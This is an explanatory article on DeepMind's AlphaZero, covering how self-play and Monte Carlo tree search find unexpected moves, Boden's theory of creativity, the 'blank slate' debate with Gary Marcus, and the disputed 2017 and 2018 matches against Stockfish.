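# AlphaZero's self-play and the question of machine originality in games and science

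## What AlphaZero is and what "original" can mean

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, announced in December 2017. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go through self-play, which means it generated its own training data by playing against itself. It had the rules but no human games, began with random moves, and went on to beat a leading program in each of the three games. Some of its moves surprised strong players, and people have cited it ever since as proof that a machine can be original. Others reply that it only searched a closed game very well. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "original" means.

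### Games with a right answer that nobody can compute

In chess, two players move pieces of six kinds on an 8 × 8 board, and each tries to trap the other's king. Shogi is a relative of chess played on a 9 × 9 board, but players can drop pieces they have captured back onto the board as their own. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Stones never move once placed, though the opponent can capture them.

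Chess, shogi and Go are games of perfect information, which means that both players can see everything relevant to the position, unlike in poker, where players hide their cards. They also involve no chance, and one side's win is the other side's loss. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that every position in such a game has a fixed result under perfect play, which a computer could in principle find by following each line of moves to the end and working backwards. A player who could do this would not need any new ideas about the game.

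Chess, shogi and Go are too large to search exhaustively. A game with about b legal moves per position that lasts about d turns can unfold in roughly bᵈ ways. With 35 moves over 80 turns, chess comes to about 10¹²³ sequences. Go, with 250 moves over 150 turns, comes to about 10³⁶⁰. Many sequences lead to the same position, so there are fewer positions than sequences, but still too many to search. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, puts chess at 10⁴⁷ positions, shogi at 10⁷¹ and Go at 10¹⁷⁰. Checkers, with about 10¹⁸ positions and typically only three moves to choose from, was just small enough for researchers to work through every relevant line and prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

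### How chess engines worked before AlphaZero

Since Claude Shannon and Alan Turing designed chess programs on paper around 1950, such programs have had two main parts, a search that looks ahead and an evaluation function that scores the positions where the search stops. Stockfish, the open-source engine that AlphaZero faced in chess, was a refined version of this design. In the version described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), human experts had specified the features that matter in a position, such as the value of each piece, the square it stands on, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The developers gave each feature a weight, set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the score was the weighted sum.

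The search assumed that each side would choose its best move. Once it found a reply that refuted a move, it could safely skip the other replies to that move, a technique called alpha-beta pruning. Stockfish also used a book of opening moves and a table of perfect play for endings with six or, in some cases, seven pieces. Much of the rest of its strength came from searching about 70 million positions a second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design.

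Almost all the chess knowledge in these engines came from people, so when an engine played a surprising move, it was always somewhat unclear how much of it came from grandmasters. The same approach failed in Go because nobody found a quick formula for judging who is ahead. Plaat's explanation is that stones stay in place and exert influence for the whole game, so the consequences of a move usually lie further ahead than a search can reach. Go programs did not improve greatly until around 2006, with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves selectively. Early versions judged a position by playing semi-random games from it and averaging the results. Programs using these versions reached a strong amateur level but did not get past it.

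AlphaZero combines this tree search with a neural network that replaces the handwritten evaluation. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and an estimate of the expected result between −1 (loss) and +1 (win), called the value. The policy narrows the search to a few promising moves, and the value lets the search stop long before the end of the game. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

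### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaZero is the third of four closely related DeepMind programs, and each removed something that people had previously supplied.

| Program | First published | Learned from human games | Used the rules to look ahead | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | No | Yes | Chess, shogi, Go |
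| MuZero | November 2019 | No | No | Chess, shogi, Go, 57 Atari video games |

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. DeepMind trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human expert's move 57% of the time in games it had not seen, and then improved it through self-play. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first win by a program over a professional on the full-sized board. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, in a match now remembered mostly for move 37 of the second game. Human games remained useful even after self-play. Silver and colleagues report in the AlphaGo paper that the search worked better with the network that imitated humans than with the stronger network produced by self-play. They presume this is because people consider a variety of promising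 moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero dropped human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of self-play, starting from random moves, the program beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. They credit the win to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They may be right, but the match does not isolate the cause, because DeepMind had also merged two networks into one, dropped the quick playouts that AlphaGo used to judge positions, and cut the input down to the stones on the board.

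AlphaZero then extended the method beyond Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each Go position into eight training positions by rotating and reflecting the board, which doesn't change the game. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did not use the extra positions. It also had to allow for draws. DeepMind otherwise used the same settings for all three games, changing only the amount of random noise that makes the program try unusual moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) call the program "a single system" in *AlphaZero*, their announcement of the full evaluation. This is true of the learning algorithm, but each game had its own trained network.

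AlphaZero looks ahead by applying the rules to work out the board after each move it considers. MuZero replaces this step with a learned model, which predicts the next internal summary of the position from the current summary and a candidate move. The network then computes the policy and value from the new summary, which need not resemble a board. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) found that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, and that the same algorithm set records for mean and median score across 57 Atari games. MuZero's predictions did not use the rules, but the real games still followed them, and MuZero learned from the positions and results of those games.

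Researchers usually compare such programs by Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score between them. A player rated D points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 50% for equal players and 79% for a gap of 230 points. On DeepMind's chart, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui is rated near 3,100 and the one that beat Lee Sedol near 3,700, a gap that predicts a score of about 97% for the later version. Only differences in rating are meaningful, and they depend on the opponents and the thinking time. Draws also compress the scale in top-level chess, so a gap of 100 points there is hard to compare with 100 points in Go. Elo measures only results, so a program could gain many points by playing well-known moves more accurately than anyone else.

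### Boden's account of creativity

Discussions of machine creativity often start from the work of Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines a creative idea or object as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She treats creativity as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how creative an idea is and in what way.

Value is usually the difficult part for computers. A program can produce new images or melodies indefinitely, but nobody has managed to state what makes one good in terms the program could apply by itself. Chess and Go largely avoid this problem because the rules determine who won. Judging a single move is less clear-cut. Nobody can search every continuation to the end of the game, so players rely on the results of games in which the move was played, or on a stronger program's evaluation.

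Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is creative in the first sense, even though Shakespeare had the idea before her. AlphaZero's chess openings are a very clear case of psychological creativity. Silver and colleagues took the twelve most common human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and found that AlphaZero frequently played every one of them during its training. Nobody had shown it these openings, which every club player already knew.

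Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. The simplest to describe is combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the chess example of Deep Blue, which produced new combinations of moves. One looked so unlike a computer's play that Kasparov accused the programmers of cheating.

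The second way, exploring, takes place inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own (often unspoken) rules. Someone who turns off the motorway onto a side road may find a village they had never heard of, though it was on the map all along. Noughts and crosses is too small a space to hold surprises, because people have played every possible move many times, but much of chess is still unexplored. In Go, professionals have closely studied corner sequences called joseki, which they regard as balanced for both sides. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, notes that AlphaGo regularly broke off a joseki a move or more before professionals would consider it finished, played elsewhere, and benefited from doing so. Leaving early had always been legal, but conventional wisdom held that it was a mistake to leave so soon.

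Transforming goes further and changes the space itself, making previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which made a ring unthinkable. Friedrich von Kekulé gave up the assumption, and a new branch of chemistry followed. The closest example in Go involves the proverb that the second line from the edge is "the route to defeat". AlphaGo repeatedly crawled along the second line, and players now credit it with a new joseki known as the giant crawl. Halina sees a compelling case that AlphaGo transformed the conceptual space of Go.

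Whether that is right depends on how the space is defined. If it is the rulebook, then everything AlphaGo did counts as exploring, because no program has altered the rules. Halina relies on Boden's own definition, in which a conceptual space is a way of thinking that a social group knows and values. On that reading the proverb was part of the space, and discarding it changed the space. Boden concedes that the line is not sharp, since any change of rule, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change was superficial or deep. But she resists the suggestion that transforming is merely exploring at a higher level, because only transforming alters at least one of the space's rules.

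### Three questions that arguments tend to merge

A novel move is one that does not appear earlier in the human record of the game, whether or not it is good. An original move must also be valuable and not simply supplied by the designers or the training data. People disagree about how much more originality requires and about whether AlphaZero meets Boden's standard.

Whether a move was new depends on the historical record. Novelty alone is easy to achieve. An untrained network plays random moves and soon reaches positions that no one has ever seen, but nearly all of them are worthless. The common openings that AlphaZero found were good but not new.

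A discovery can be original in the sense that the machine made it without being told, which we can judge by looking at what people supplied. Silver and colleagues list four things they gave AlphaZero: an input format that matches the grid of the board, the rules (including details such as castling and repetition), the typical number of legal moves, which sets the level of random noise, and a maximum game length. The list includes no openings, piece values or endgame tables. Deep Blue's new combinations depended on far more human help. AlphaGo had trained on human games before it played its second-line crawl, although the crawl went against what those players believed.

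Even when designers give a program very little, they can still supply the important part of a discovery. Boden describes the BACON programs, begun in the 1970s, which derived Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data. Their designers had told them to look for mathematical relationships, starting with the simplest, and she suggests that the real breakthrough in physics was to ask whether such relationships existed at all. Similarly, DeepMind gave AlphaZero the problem of winning a particular game under particular rules. But Boden is just as critical of the claim that a computer can't be creative because it only does what its program tells it to. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him, which he could hardly have told it how to do.

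**Does the ability reach beyond the game?** A move can be new and entirely the machine's own discovery while the skill behind it is useless for anything else. People transfer skills between games fairly easily. After a short explanation, a Go player can adjust to Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for holding all four corners. As Halina points out, when DeepMind calls AlphaZero general, it means that engineers can train the same algorithm from scratch on another game. The network that learned shogi started from random moves and used nothing from the one that learned chess.

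## How self-play finds moves nobody taught it

AlphaZero's training repeats two steps. The program plays games against itself, choosing each move with a search guided by its neural network. It then adjusts the network to better predict which moves the search chose and who won. New moves arise when the search chooses a move that the network had rated as very unlikely. Training then makes the network suggest that move from the start.

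### Turning a position into probabilities

A neural network works on numbers, so AlphaZero first converts the position into a stack of grids the size of the board. In chess, it uses one 8 × 8 grid for each of the six kinds of piece on each side, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 everywhere else. Two more grids mark repeated positions. The program makes these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it. It then adds seven grids for facts that the pieces don't show, such as whose turn it is and whether each side can still castle, for a total of 119. Shogi needs 362 grids, because it has more kinds of piece and players can hold captured ones, while Go needs only 17.

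The output has a similar layout. For each square a piece might leave, the network produces 73 numbers: 56 for moves along a line (eight directions, up to seven squares), eight for knight moves, and nine for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. That gives 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 conceivable moves. The program sets the numbers for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, which gives the policy. This format encodes how pieces move but not which moves are good. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves without the board layout, which trained slightly slower but reached almost the same final result.

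AlphaZero computes its output from its input with a convolutional network, a type developed for recognising images. Each layer recalculates the numbers at every point of the board from the 3 × 3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere. This suits Go, where stones interact with their neighbours and a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. AlphaZero used the same design for all three games, although it suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn has extra options on its starting square.

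The same network also outputs the value. AlphaGo had used separate networks for the policy and the value. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that merging them made the program slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting results, and raised its strength by about 600 Elo. They attributed the gain partly to faster computation, but mostly to training the network to represent the position in a way that serves both purposes.

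### One search, step by step

Before each move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It adds one new position at a time, and DeepMind calls each addition a simulation, although the program doesn't play the game through to the end. For every move in the tree, it stores the probability that the policy gave the move before any search (the prior), the number of times the search has visited the move, and the average value of the positions found beyond it.

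A simulation has four phases:

1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program follows the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on until it reaches a position that it has not evaluated yet.
2. Expansion. It adds that position to the tree, together with all the legal moves from it, each with zero visits.
3. Evaluation. The network calculates priors for those moves and a value for the position. If the game is already over there, the program uses the real result.
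4. Backup. The program goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move and updates its average value. It flips the value at every step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The score that decides which move to follow is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value of the move so far, P is its prior, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c is a constant that the designers choose. Everything after Q is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves that the network considers likely, it shrinks each time the search visits the move, and it creeps upwards while the search is busy with other moves. Early on, the priors largely decide where the search goes. After many visits the bonus fades and the average value decides.

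During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations per move. For the first 30 moves of a game (15 by each side), it picks a move at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one, so that the games differ. After that it always plays the most-visited move, as it does in matches.

Averaging values is also why AlphaZero's network could compete with a fast handwritten evaluation. The network makes some large errors. Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, passes a single best line back to the root, so with this network it would tend to pick the position the network overrated most. AlphaZero averages over many positions, and Silver and colleagues argue in the 2017 preprint that the errors then tend to cancel out.

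### How a 1% move wins the search

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives the usual move a prior of 0.99 and the unlikely move 0.01, but the unlikely move is better, with a value of 0.30 against 0.05. In this example, c is 1.5 and a move with no visits counts as worth 0. Every visit to a move returns the same value, though in a real search the averages change as the tree gets deeper.

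Both scores are zero before the first simulation, and the example breaks the tie in favour of the usual move. After one visit, the usual move scores 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.99 × √1 / 2 = 0.79, and the unlikely move scores 0 + 1.5 × 0.01 × √1 / 1 = 0.015. The search therefore keeps visiting the usual move, but the gap narrows with every visit.

| Simulations done | Visits, usual move | Visits, unlikely move | Score, usual move | Score, unlikely move | Next visit goes to |
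|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7925 | 0.0150 | usual |
| 137 | 137 | 0 | 0.1760 | 0.1756 | usual |
| 138 | 138 | 0 | 0.1755 | 0.1762 | unlikely |
| 139 | 138 | 1 | 0.1760 | 0.3884 | unlikely |
| 552 | 138 | 414 | 0.3010 | 0.3008 | usual |
| 800 | 167 | 633 | | | search ends |

The 139th simulation is the first to try the unlikely move. It returns 0.30, which more than doubles the move's score, and the next 413 simulations all choose the same move. After that many simulations without a visit, the usual move's bonus has grown back, and the search returns to it now and then. After 800 simulations the unlikely move has 633 visits, or 79%, and the program will probably play it.

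The network has not changed at all up to this point. Training changes it, by adjusting the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between v, the value the network gave a position, and z, the result of the game for the player to move there (−1, 0 or +1). If v was 0.05 and that player went on to win, the error is 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

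The middle term compares the network's probabilities p with π, the share of visits that each move received in the search, and is smallest when the two match. In the example it starts at about 3.65, because the network gave 1% to a move that received 79% of the visits. It would fall to about 0.51 if the network gave each move exactly its share of the visits. The last term penalises large weights (θ stands for all the weights, and k is 0.0001), which discourages the network from memorising chance details of particular games.

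Suppose the network fits this target perfectly, so that its priors become 0.21 and 0.79. If the program searches the same position again, the better move receives about 96% of the visits. The move has gone from 1% to 79% to 96% in two rounds, without any human games. In practice each step is much smaller, because the network has to fit millions of positions with the same weights.

Training the network on the results of its searches lets its play move away from the policy it started with. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because the move probabilities it returns are usually much stronger than the network's own. Once the network suggests the better move, later searches explore the positions that follow it, which earlier versions rarely reached, and may find further unlikely moves there. A strategy that needs several unusual moves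 in a row can develop this way, even if no single search could have found all of it.

The AlphaGo Zero paper also indicates how much the search adds. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without lookahead and 5,185 with search. Training transfers some of that advantage to the network, so later searches start from a stronger network.

### The loop over millions of games

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but it published pseudocode with the full paper in *Science*. The GitHub user erenon posted a copy, *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018). In it, 5,000 processes play games in parallel and add them to a store of the latest million games. A separate process repeatedly picks 4,096 random positions from the store and adjusts the network's weights. After every 1,000 adjustments, the players receive the new network. AlphaGo Zero had promoted a new network only if it won more than 55% of its games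 against the current best, but AlphaZero has no such test and always uses the latest version.

At first, the network's probabilities and values are meaningless. The first reliable information comes from the ends of games, where the rules determine who won. The value becomes accurate for positions near the end, then for positions from which a search can reach those, and so on back towards the opening. AlphaGo Zero's training games show this gradual progress. After three hours it chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours its play showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found several standard corner sequences and later favoured variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later.

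Random noise keeps the program from settling too early. Before each search in training, the program replaces every prior P at the root with 0.75 × P + 0.25 × η, where the η are random shares that add up to 1. It draws the shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting α controls how even they are. At the low values of α DeepMind used, most moves get almost nothing and a few get a large boost. The search can still reject a boosted move after looking at it.

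The training figures in the table come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) and its 2017 preprint.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 140 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Thinking time per move | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | 0.2 s |
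| Noise setting α | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Overtook | Stockfish after 4 hours | Elmo, a champion shogi program, after 2 hours | the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after 30 hours |

The preprint had given 21 million games and 34 hours for Go. Yamashita (2019) compared the two versions in *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post on a computer Go mailing list, and found that the chess and shogi figures had not changed.

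AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, a figure people often quote without mentioning the hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, to play the games, and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The first-generation chips played about 1,360 games of chess per second. A single one would have needed about five years to play the chess games and almost 180 years to play the Go games. AlphaZero learned in little time, but from far more games than any person could play. Silver and colleagues report that independent training runs reached similar strength, so the result did not depend on a lucky start.

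### What can keep a good move hidden

The example above worked because 800 simulations were enough for the search to try the unlikely move. With only 100, the search would never have tried it, and the network would have learned to give it even less than 1%. Search would then have made the policy more confident in its existing preference without improving it. Even with 800 simulations, the search in this example never reaches a move whose prior is below about 0.24%.

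The starting value of an unvisited move matters just as much. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide from the open-source project that rebuilt AlphaZero for chess, calls this value "first play urgency". The AlphaGo Zero paper sets it to 0 on a scale from −1 to +1, which assumes an even game, and the example does the same. DeepMind's pseudocode for AlphaZero also uses 0, but its search keeps values between 0 and 1, so an unvisited move counts as a certain loss. The pseudocode also sets c to 1.25, rising slowly with the number of visits. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, posted the same constants in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018).

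With those settings, the search would first try the unlikely move in the example after roughly 1,740 simulations, more than twice as many as AlphaZero ran per move in training, so it needs the noise to raise the move's prior. Raising the prior from 1% to about 1.6% is just enough for the search to try the move before it ends, and raising it to 5% gets the move tried after about 105 simulations. Over millions of games, some searches will include a boost of that size. Whether AlphaZero makes a particular discovery can therefore depend on chance and on constants that people picked.

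A wrong value estimate is harder to overcome. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves the policy only if the value estimates are accurate enough. Suppose the network in the example values the position after the unlikely move at −0.10 when it is worth 0.30. The search first tries the move after 138 simulations, gets a poor result, and returns to it only once. The move ends with 2 of 800 visits, or 0.25%, so training lowers its 1% prior.

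Self-play tends to correct the network when it overrates a move, because the program plays the move, loses games, and learns a lower value from the results. If the network underrates a move, the program rarely plays it and so gets few results that could correct the mistake. The program can still find the move through the noise added to its search, the random choice among visited moves early in the game, or a deeper search that overcomes the network's low first estimate. Self-play can therefore miss good moves for a long time, and a trained program's low rating of a move is weaker evidence that the move is bad than a high rating is that a move is good.

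Later researchers changed the search to work with few simulations. The best-known method, which Danihelka and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses Gumbel noise, a kind of random number that makes it easy to draw several different moves according to their probabilities. As *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes it, the program draws a few candidate moves at the root, divides the simulations among them, drops the weaker half, and repeats until one remains. Because most moves have no visits, it builds the training target from estimated values instead of visit counts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this search provably improves on the prior, a guarantee that is unusual among variants of Monte Carlo tree search. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several search rules in chess and on a 9 × 9 Go board, giving every program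 the same networks so that any difference in strength comes from the search.

Self-play is not the only way to find moves that people would not expect. AlphaGo had learned from human games, and *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains that the famous "1 in 10,000" chance of a human playing move 37 came from the network that imitated human players. The search chose the move anyway. In the example above, the search would need about 130,000 simulations before it first looked at a move with a prior that low, so a long search during a game can also overrule a policy. With self-play, the network also keeps the result, so the next search doesn't need to find the move again.

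### What people supplied

DeepMind's own short list of what it gave AlphaZero covers only knowledge of the game. The full set of human contributions is longer:

- The rules, which the program uses to generate legal moves, to work out the position after each move, and to recognise the end of a game.
- The signal for winning. People decided that the program should maximise its expected result, with a draw halfway between a win and a loss, and that an overlong game of chess or shogi counts as a draw.
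- A network shaped like a board, with convolutional layers that DeepMind had already used successfully for Go.
- Monte Carlo tree search, including the selection rule and the idea of training the network on visit counts.
- Settings such as the size of the network, the constant c, the amount of noise and the 800 simulations. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically for strength at Go and reused them for chess and shogi, apart from the noise.

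*Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* treats such settings as a bias in the search. The 1% move shows why, since a small change in the constant determines whether the program ever examines that move. The setting affects how far the search departs from its current preferences, whatever they are, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of chess move.

### The dispute over the blank slate

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this overstated in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats the abilities of any person or machine as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. AlphaZero has a good deal of each of the first three, while a blank slate would have almost none. Its programmers wrote the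 tree search, so training did not have to discover it. They also chose the convolutional layers and supplied the rules and the board.

Marcus supports this by comparing AlphaGo with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which came closer to a blank slate because it had the pixels, the score and the joystick controls but no rules and no tree search. He assumes that the Atari system could not have mastered Go without changes, and infers that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra structure. For him the lesson is "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". The inference is plausible, but he reports no test of the Atari system on Go and only suspects that DeepMind tried it and did not publish the failure.

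He also points out that AlphaZero's built-in equipment is in some ways more specialised than a person's, since nobody is born with the rules of Go or Monte Carlo tree search.

Part of the disagreement is about the phrase *tabula rasa*, which Silver and colleagues define in the *Science* paper as learning "without domain-specific human knowledge or data". By that definition, a general search method doesn't count against the claim, because it contains no information about chess. The rules do contain such information, and DeepMind openly lists them as an exception. Marcus is right that the program did not start from nothing and that a casual reader of the AlphaGo Zero abstract could think otherwise.

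AlphaZero's built-in parts include none of the chess strategy that people wrote into earlier engines. The search method could not have supplied such ideas either, because AlphaZero used the same search and the same type of network for chess, shogi and Go. Whatever makes its chess differ from its Go must have come from the rules and from the games it played. Garry Kasparov made a stronger claim in an editorial for *Science*, which ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* quotes. He wrote that programs usually reflect their programmers' prejudices, but that AlphaZero "programs itself", so its style "reflects the truth". The claim about truth goes too far, because AlphaZero's style reflects what its search happened to reach, and that can fall short of the truth, as the section above on hidden moves shows.

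One of Marcus's examples of built-in knowledge was AlphaGo Zero's use of rotated and reflected Go boards. The later AlphaZero did not use them, yet it became at least as strong as the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It needed more games, 140 million against 4.9 million, though the two runs also differed in other ways, including the number of simulations per move. This fits the view that built-in knowledge reduces the experience a system needs but isn't strictly necessary.

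Marcus predicted that a system able to handle both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system had. MuZero, by Schrittwieser and colleagues, handled both with one algorithm and a learned model. Its lookahead did not use the rules, one of the largest items on Marcus's list, though its training games still followed them. MuZero kept the tree search, which Marcus considered most important.

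## What the matches against other programs showed

DeepMind measured AlphaZero's strength by playing it against Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and its own AlphaGo Zero in Go. DeepMind published the first matches in a December 2017 preprint, and chess programmers criticised them as unfair to Stockfish. A year later it published a longer set, played under stricter conditions, in *Science*. AlphaZero won the main chess, shogi and Go matches both times, but its lead over Stockfish was about half as large the second time.

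### The first matches, in 2017

Each match had 100 games, with one minute per move. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero each ran on a single machine with four TPUs. Stockfish and Elmo used 64 threads (streams of computation running in parallel on ordinary processors) and 1 GB of memory to store positions they had already analysed. In shogi, AlphaZero examined 40,000 positions a second and Elmo examined 35 million, 875 times as many. The ratio was the same in chess.

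| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero as White (win–draw–loss) | AlphaZero as Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 25–25–0 | 3–47–0 | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 43–2–5 | 47–0–3 | 90–2–8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 31–0–19 | 29–0–21 | 60–0–40 |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish 64–36, counting each draw as half a point, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Most of the lead came from its games with White, where it scored 75%, compared with 53% with Black. ChessBase called this imbalance very unusual, because White normally scores around 55%.

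To check whether AlphaZero's wins depended on steering games into a few openings that suited it, DeepMind played 100 more games from each of the twelve most popular human openings. Over these 1,200 games AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. ChessBase notes one weak spot, the Kan variation of the Sicilian Defence, where AlphaZero lost one set of 50 games by 3 wins to 7, though it won clearly when the two programs swapped sides.

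The Go result is less impressive than it looks because AlphaZero played a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days and 700,000 steps. DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for 40 days and 3.1 million steps.

### The complaints about Stockfish's settings

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the chess score was not very meaningful. In a statement published by Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, he gave four reasons:

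- Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them. A fixed minute per move made that work useless.
- Stockfish ran with far more threads than anyone had tested properly.
- Its memory was much too small for that many threads. An engine that runs out of room has to overwrite stored results and may have to calculate them again.
- The version was a year old.

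Romstad expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions. He also thought AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it. He said the match compared "apples to orangutans" because one program ran on ordinary computers and the other on custom chips that nobody could buy.

AlphaZero needed only four TPUs to play, though DeepMind used thousands to train it. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, was wrong about AlphaZero's hardware when he complained to Doggers that it was using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish had something like Nakamura's laptop.

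His other complaint, that DeepMind had not given Stockfish an opening book, was better, because Stockfish's developers expected it to play its first moves from one. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* quotes him calling the match "dishonest" and doubting that "God himself" could score 75% with White against a Stockfish without handicaps. He still thought AlphaZero would have won, but by a smaller margin. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival engine Komodo, also objected to the missing book.

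### The second matches, in 2018

For the *Science* paper, DeepMind copied the settings of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), an online tournament for chess programs, which Stockfish 8 had won in 2016. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, to divide as it liked. AlphaZero used a crude rule, spending a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 GB of memory and tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and 44 cores. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million.

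In 1,000 games from the normal starting position, AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5, a lead of about 52 Elo points. Draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted, so the 2017 conditions probably helped AlphaZero. But DeepMind changed the time control, the memory and the number of threads all at once, and longer thinking time tends to produce more draws anyway. The two matches therefore can't show how much each condition that critics complained about affected the results.

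DeepMind responded to the complaint that AlphaZero had played an old version of Stockfish by testing it against a development version from January 2018. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that the results were nearly identical to those against the older version.

The opening book made more of a difference. DeepMind gave one version of Stockfish a strong book called Cerebellum, and this version won a substantial number of games when AlphaZero had Black, though not enough to win the match. A fixed book tends to produce the same game over and over, so AlphaZero chose its opening moves with a little randomness, and Silver and colleagues report that this led to some extra losses. Chess for All Ages' *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019) quotes Matthew Lai as saying that critics would have found a bad line in any book. The team chose Cerebellum because Stockfish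 had generated it.

DeepMind also repeated the test from the twelve human openings, now with 400 games each, and AlphaZero won all twelve matches. It won another match from the 50 openings of the 2016 TCEC final, with 100 games from each. Both programs lost more often there because many of those openings favour one side. McGourty singles out AlphaZero's games with Black in this match as one of its few signs of weakness.

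The complaint about hardware is the hardest to answer. Stockfish cannot use TPUs or graphics cards, and AlphaZero was designed for them, so no single machine is fair to both. Silver and colleagues say that a first-generation TPU runs a network roughly as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card on general sale, but that the two are not directly comparable. DeepMind's best evidence comes from games in which it cut AlphaZero's thinking time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, or about 18 minutes per game against three hours. Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth of Stockfish's time.

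Cutting a program's time to a tenth has much the same effect as running it on chips a tenth as fast. The hardware could therefore have decided the match only if four TPUs gave AlphaZero more than a tenfold advantage. Whether they did depends on whether one compares price, electricity use or arithmetic speed, and I don't think a match could settle that.

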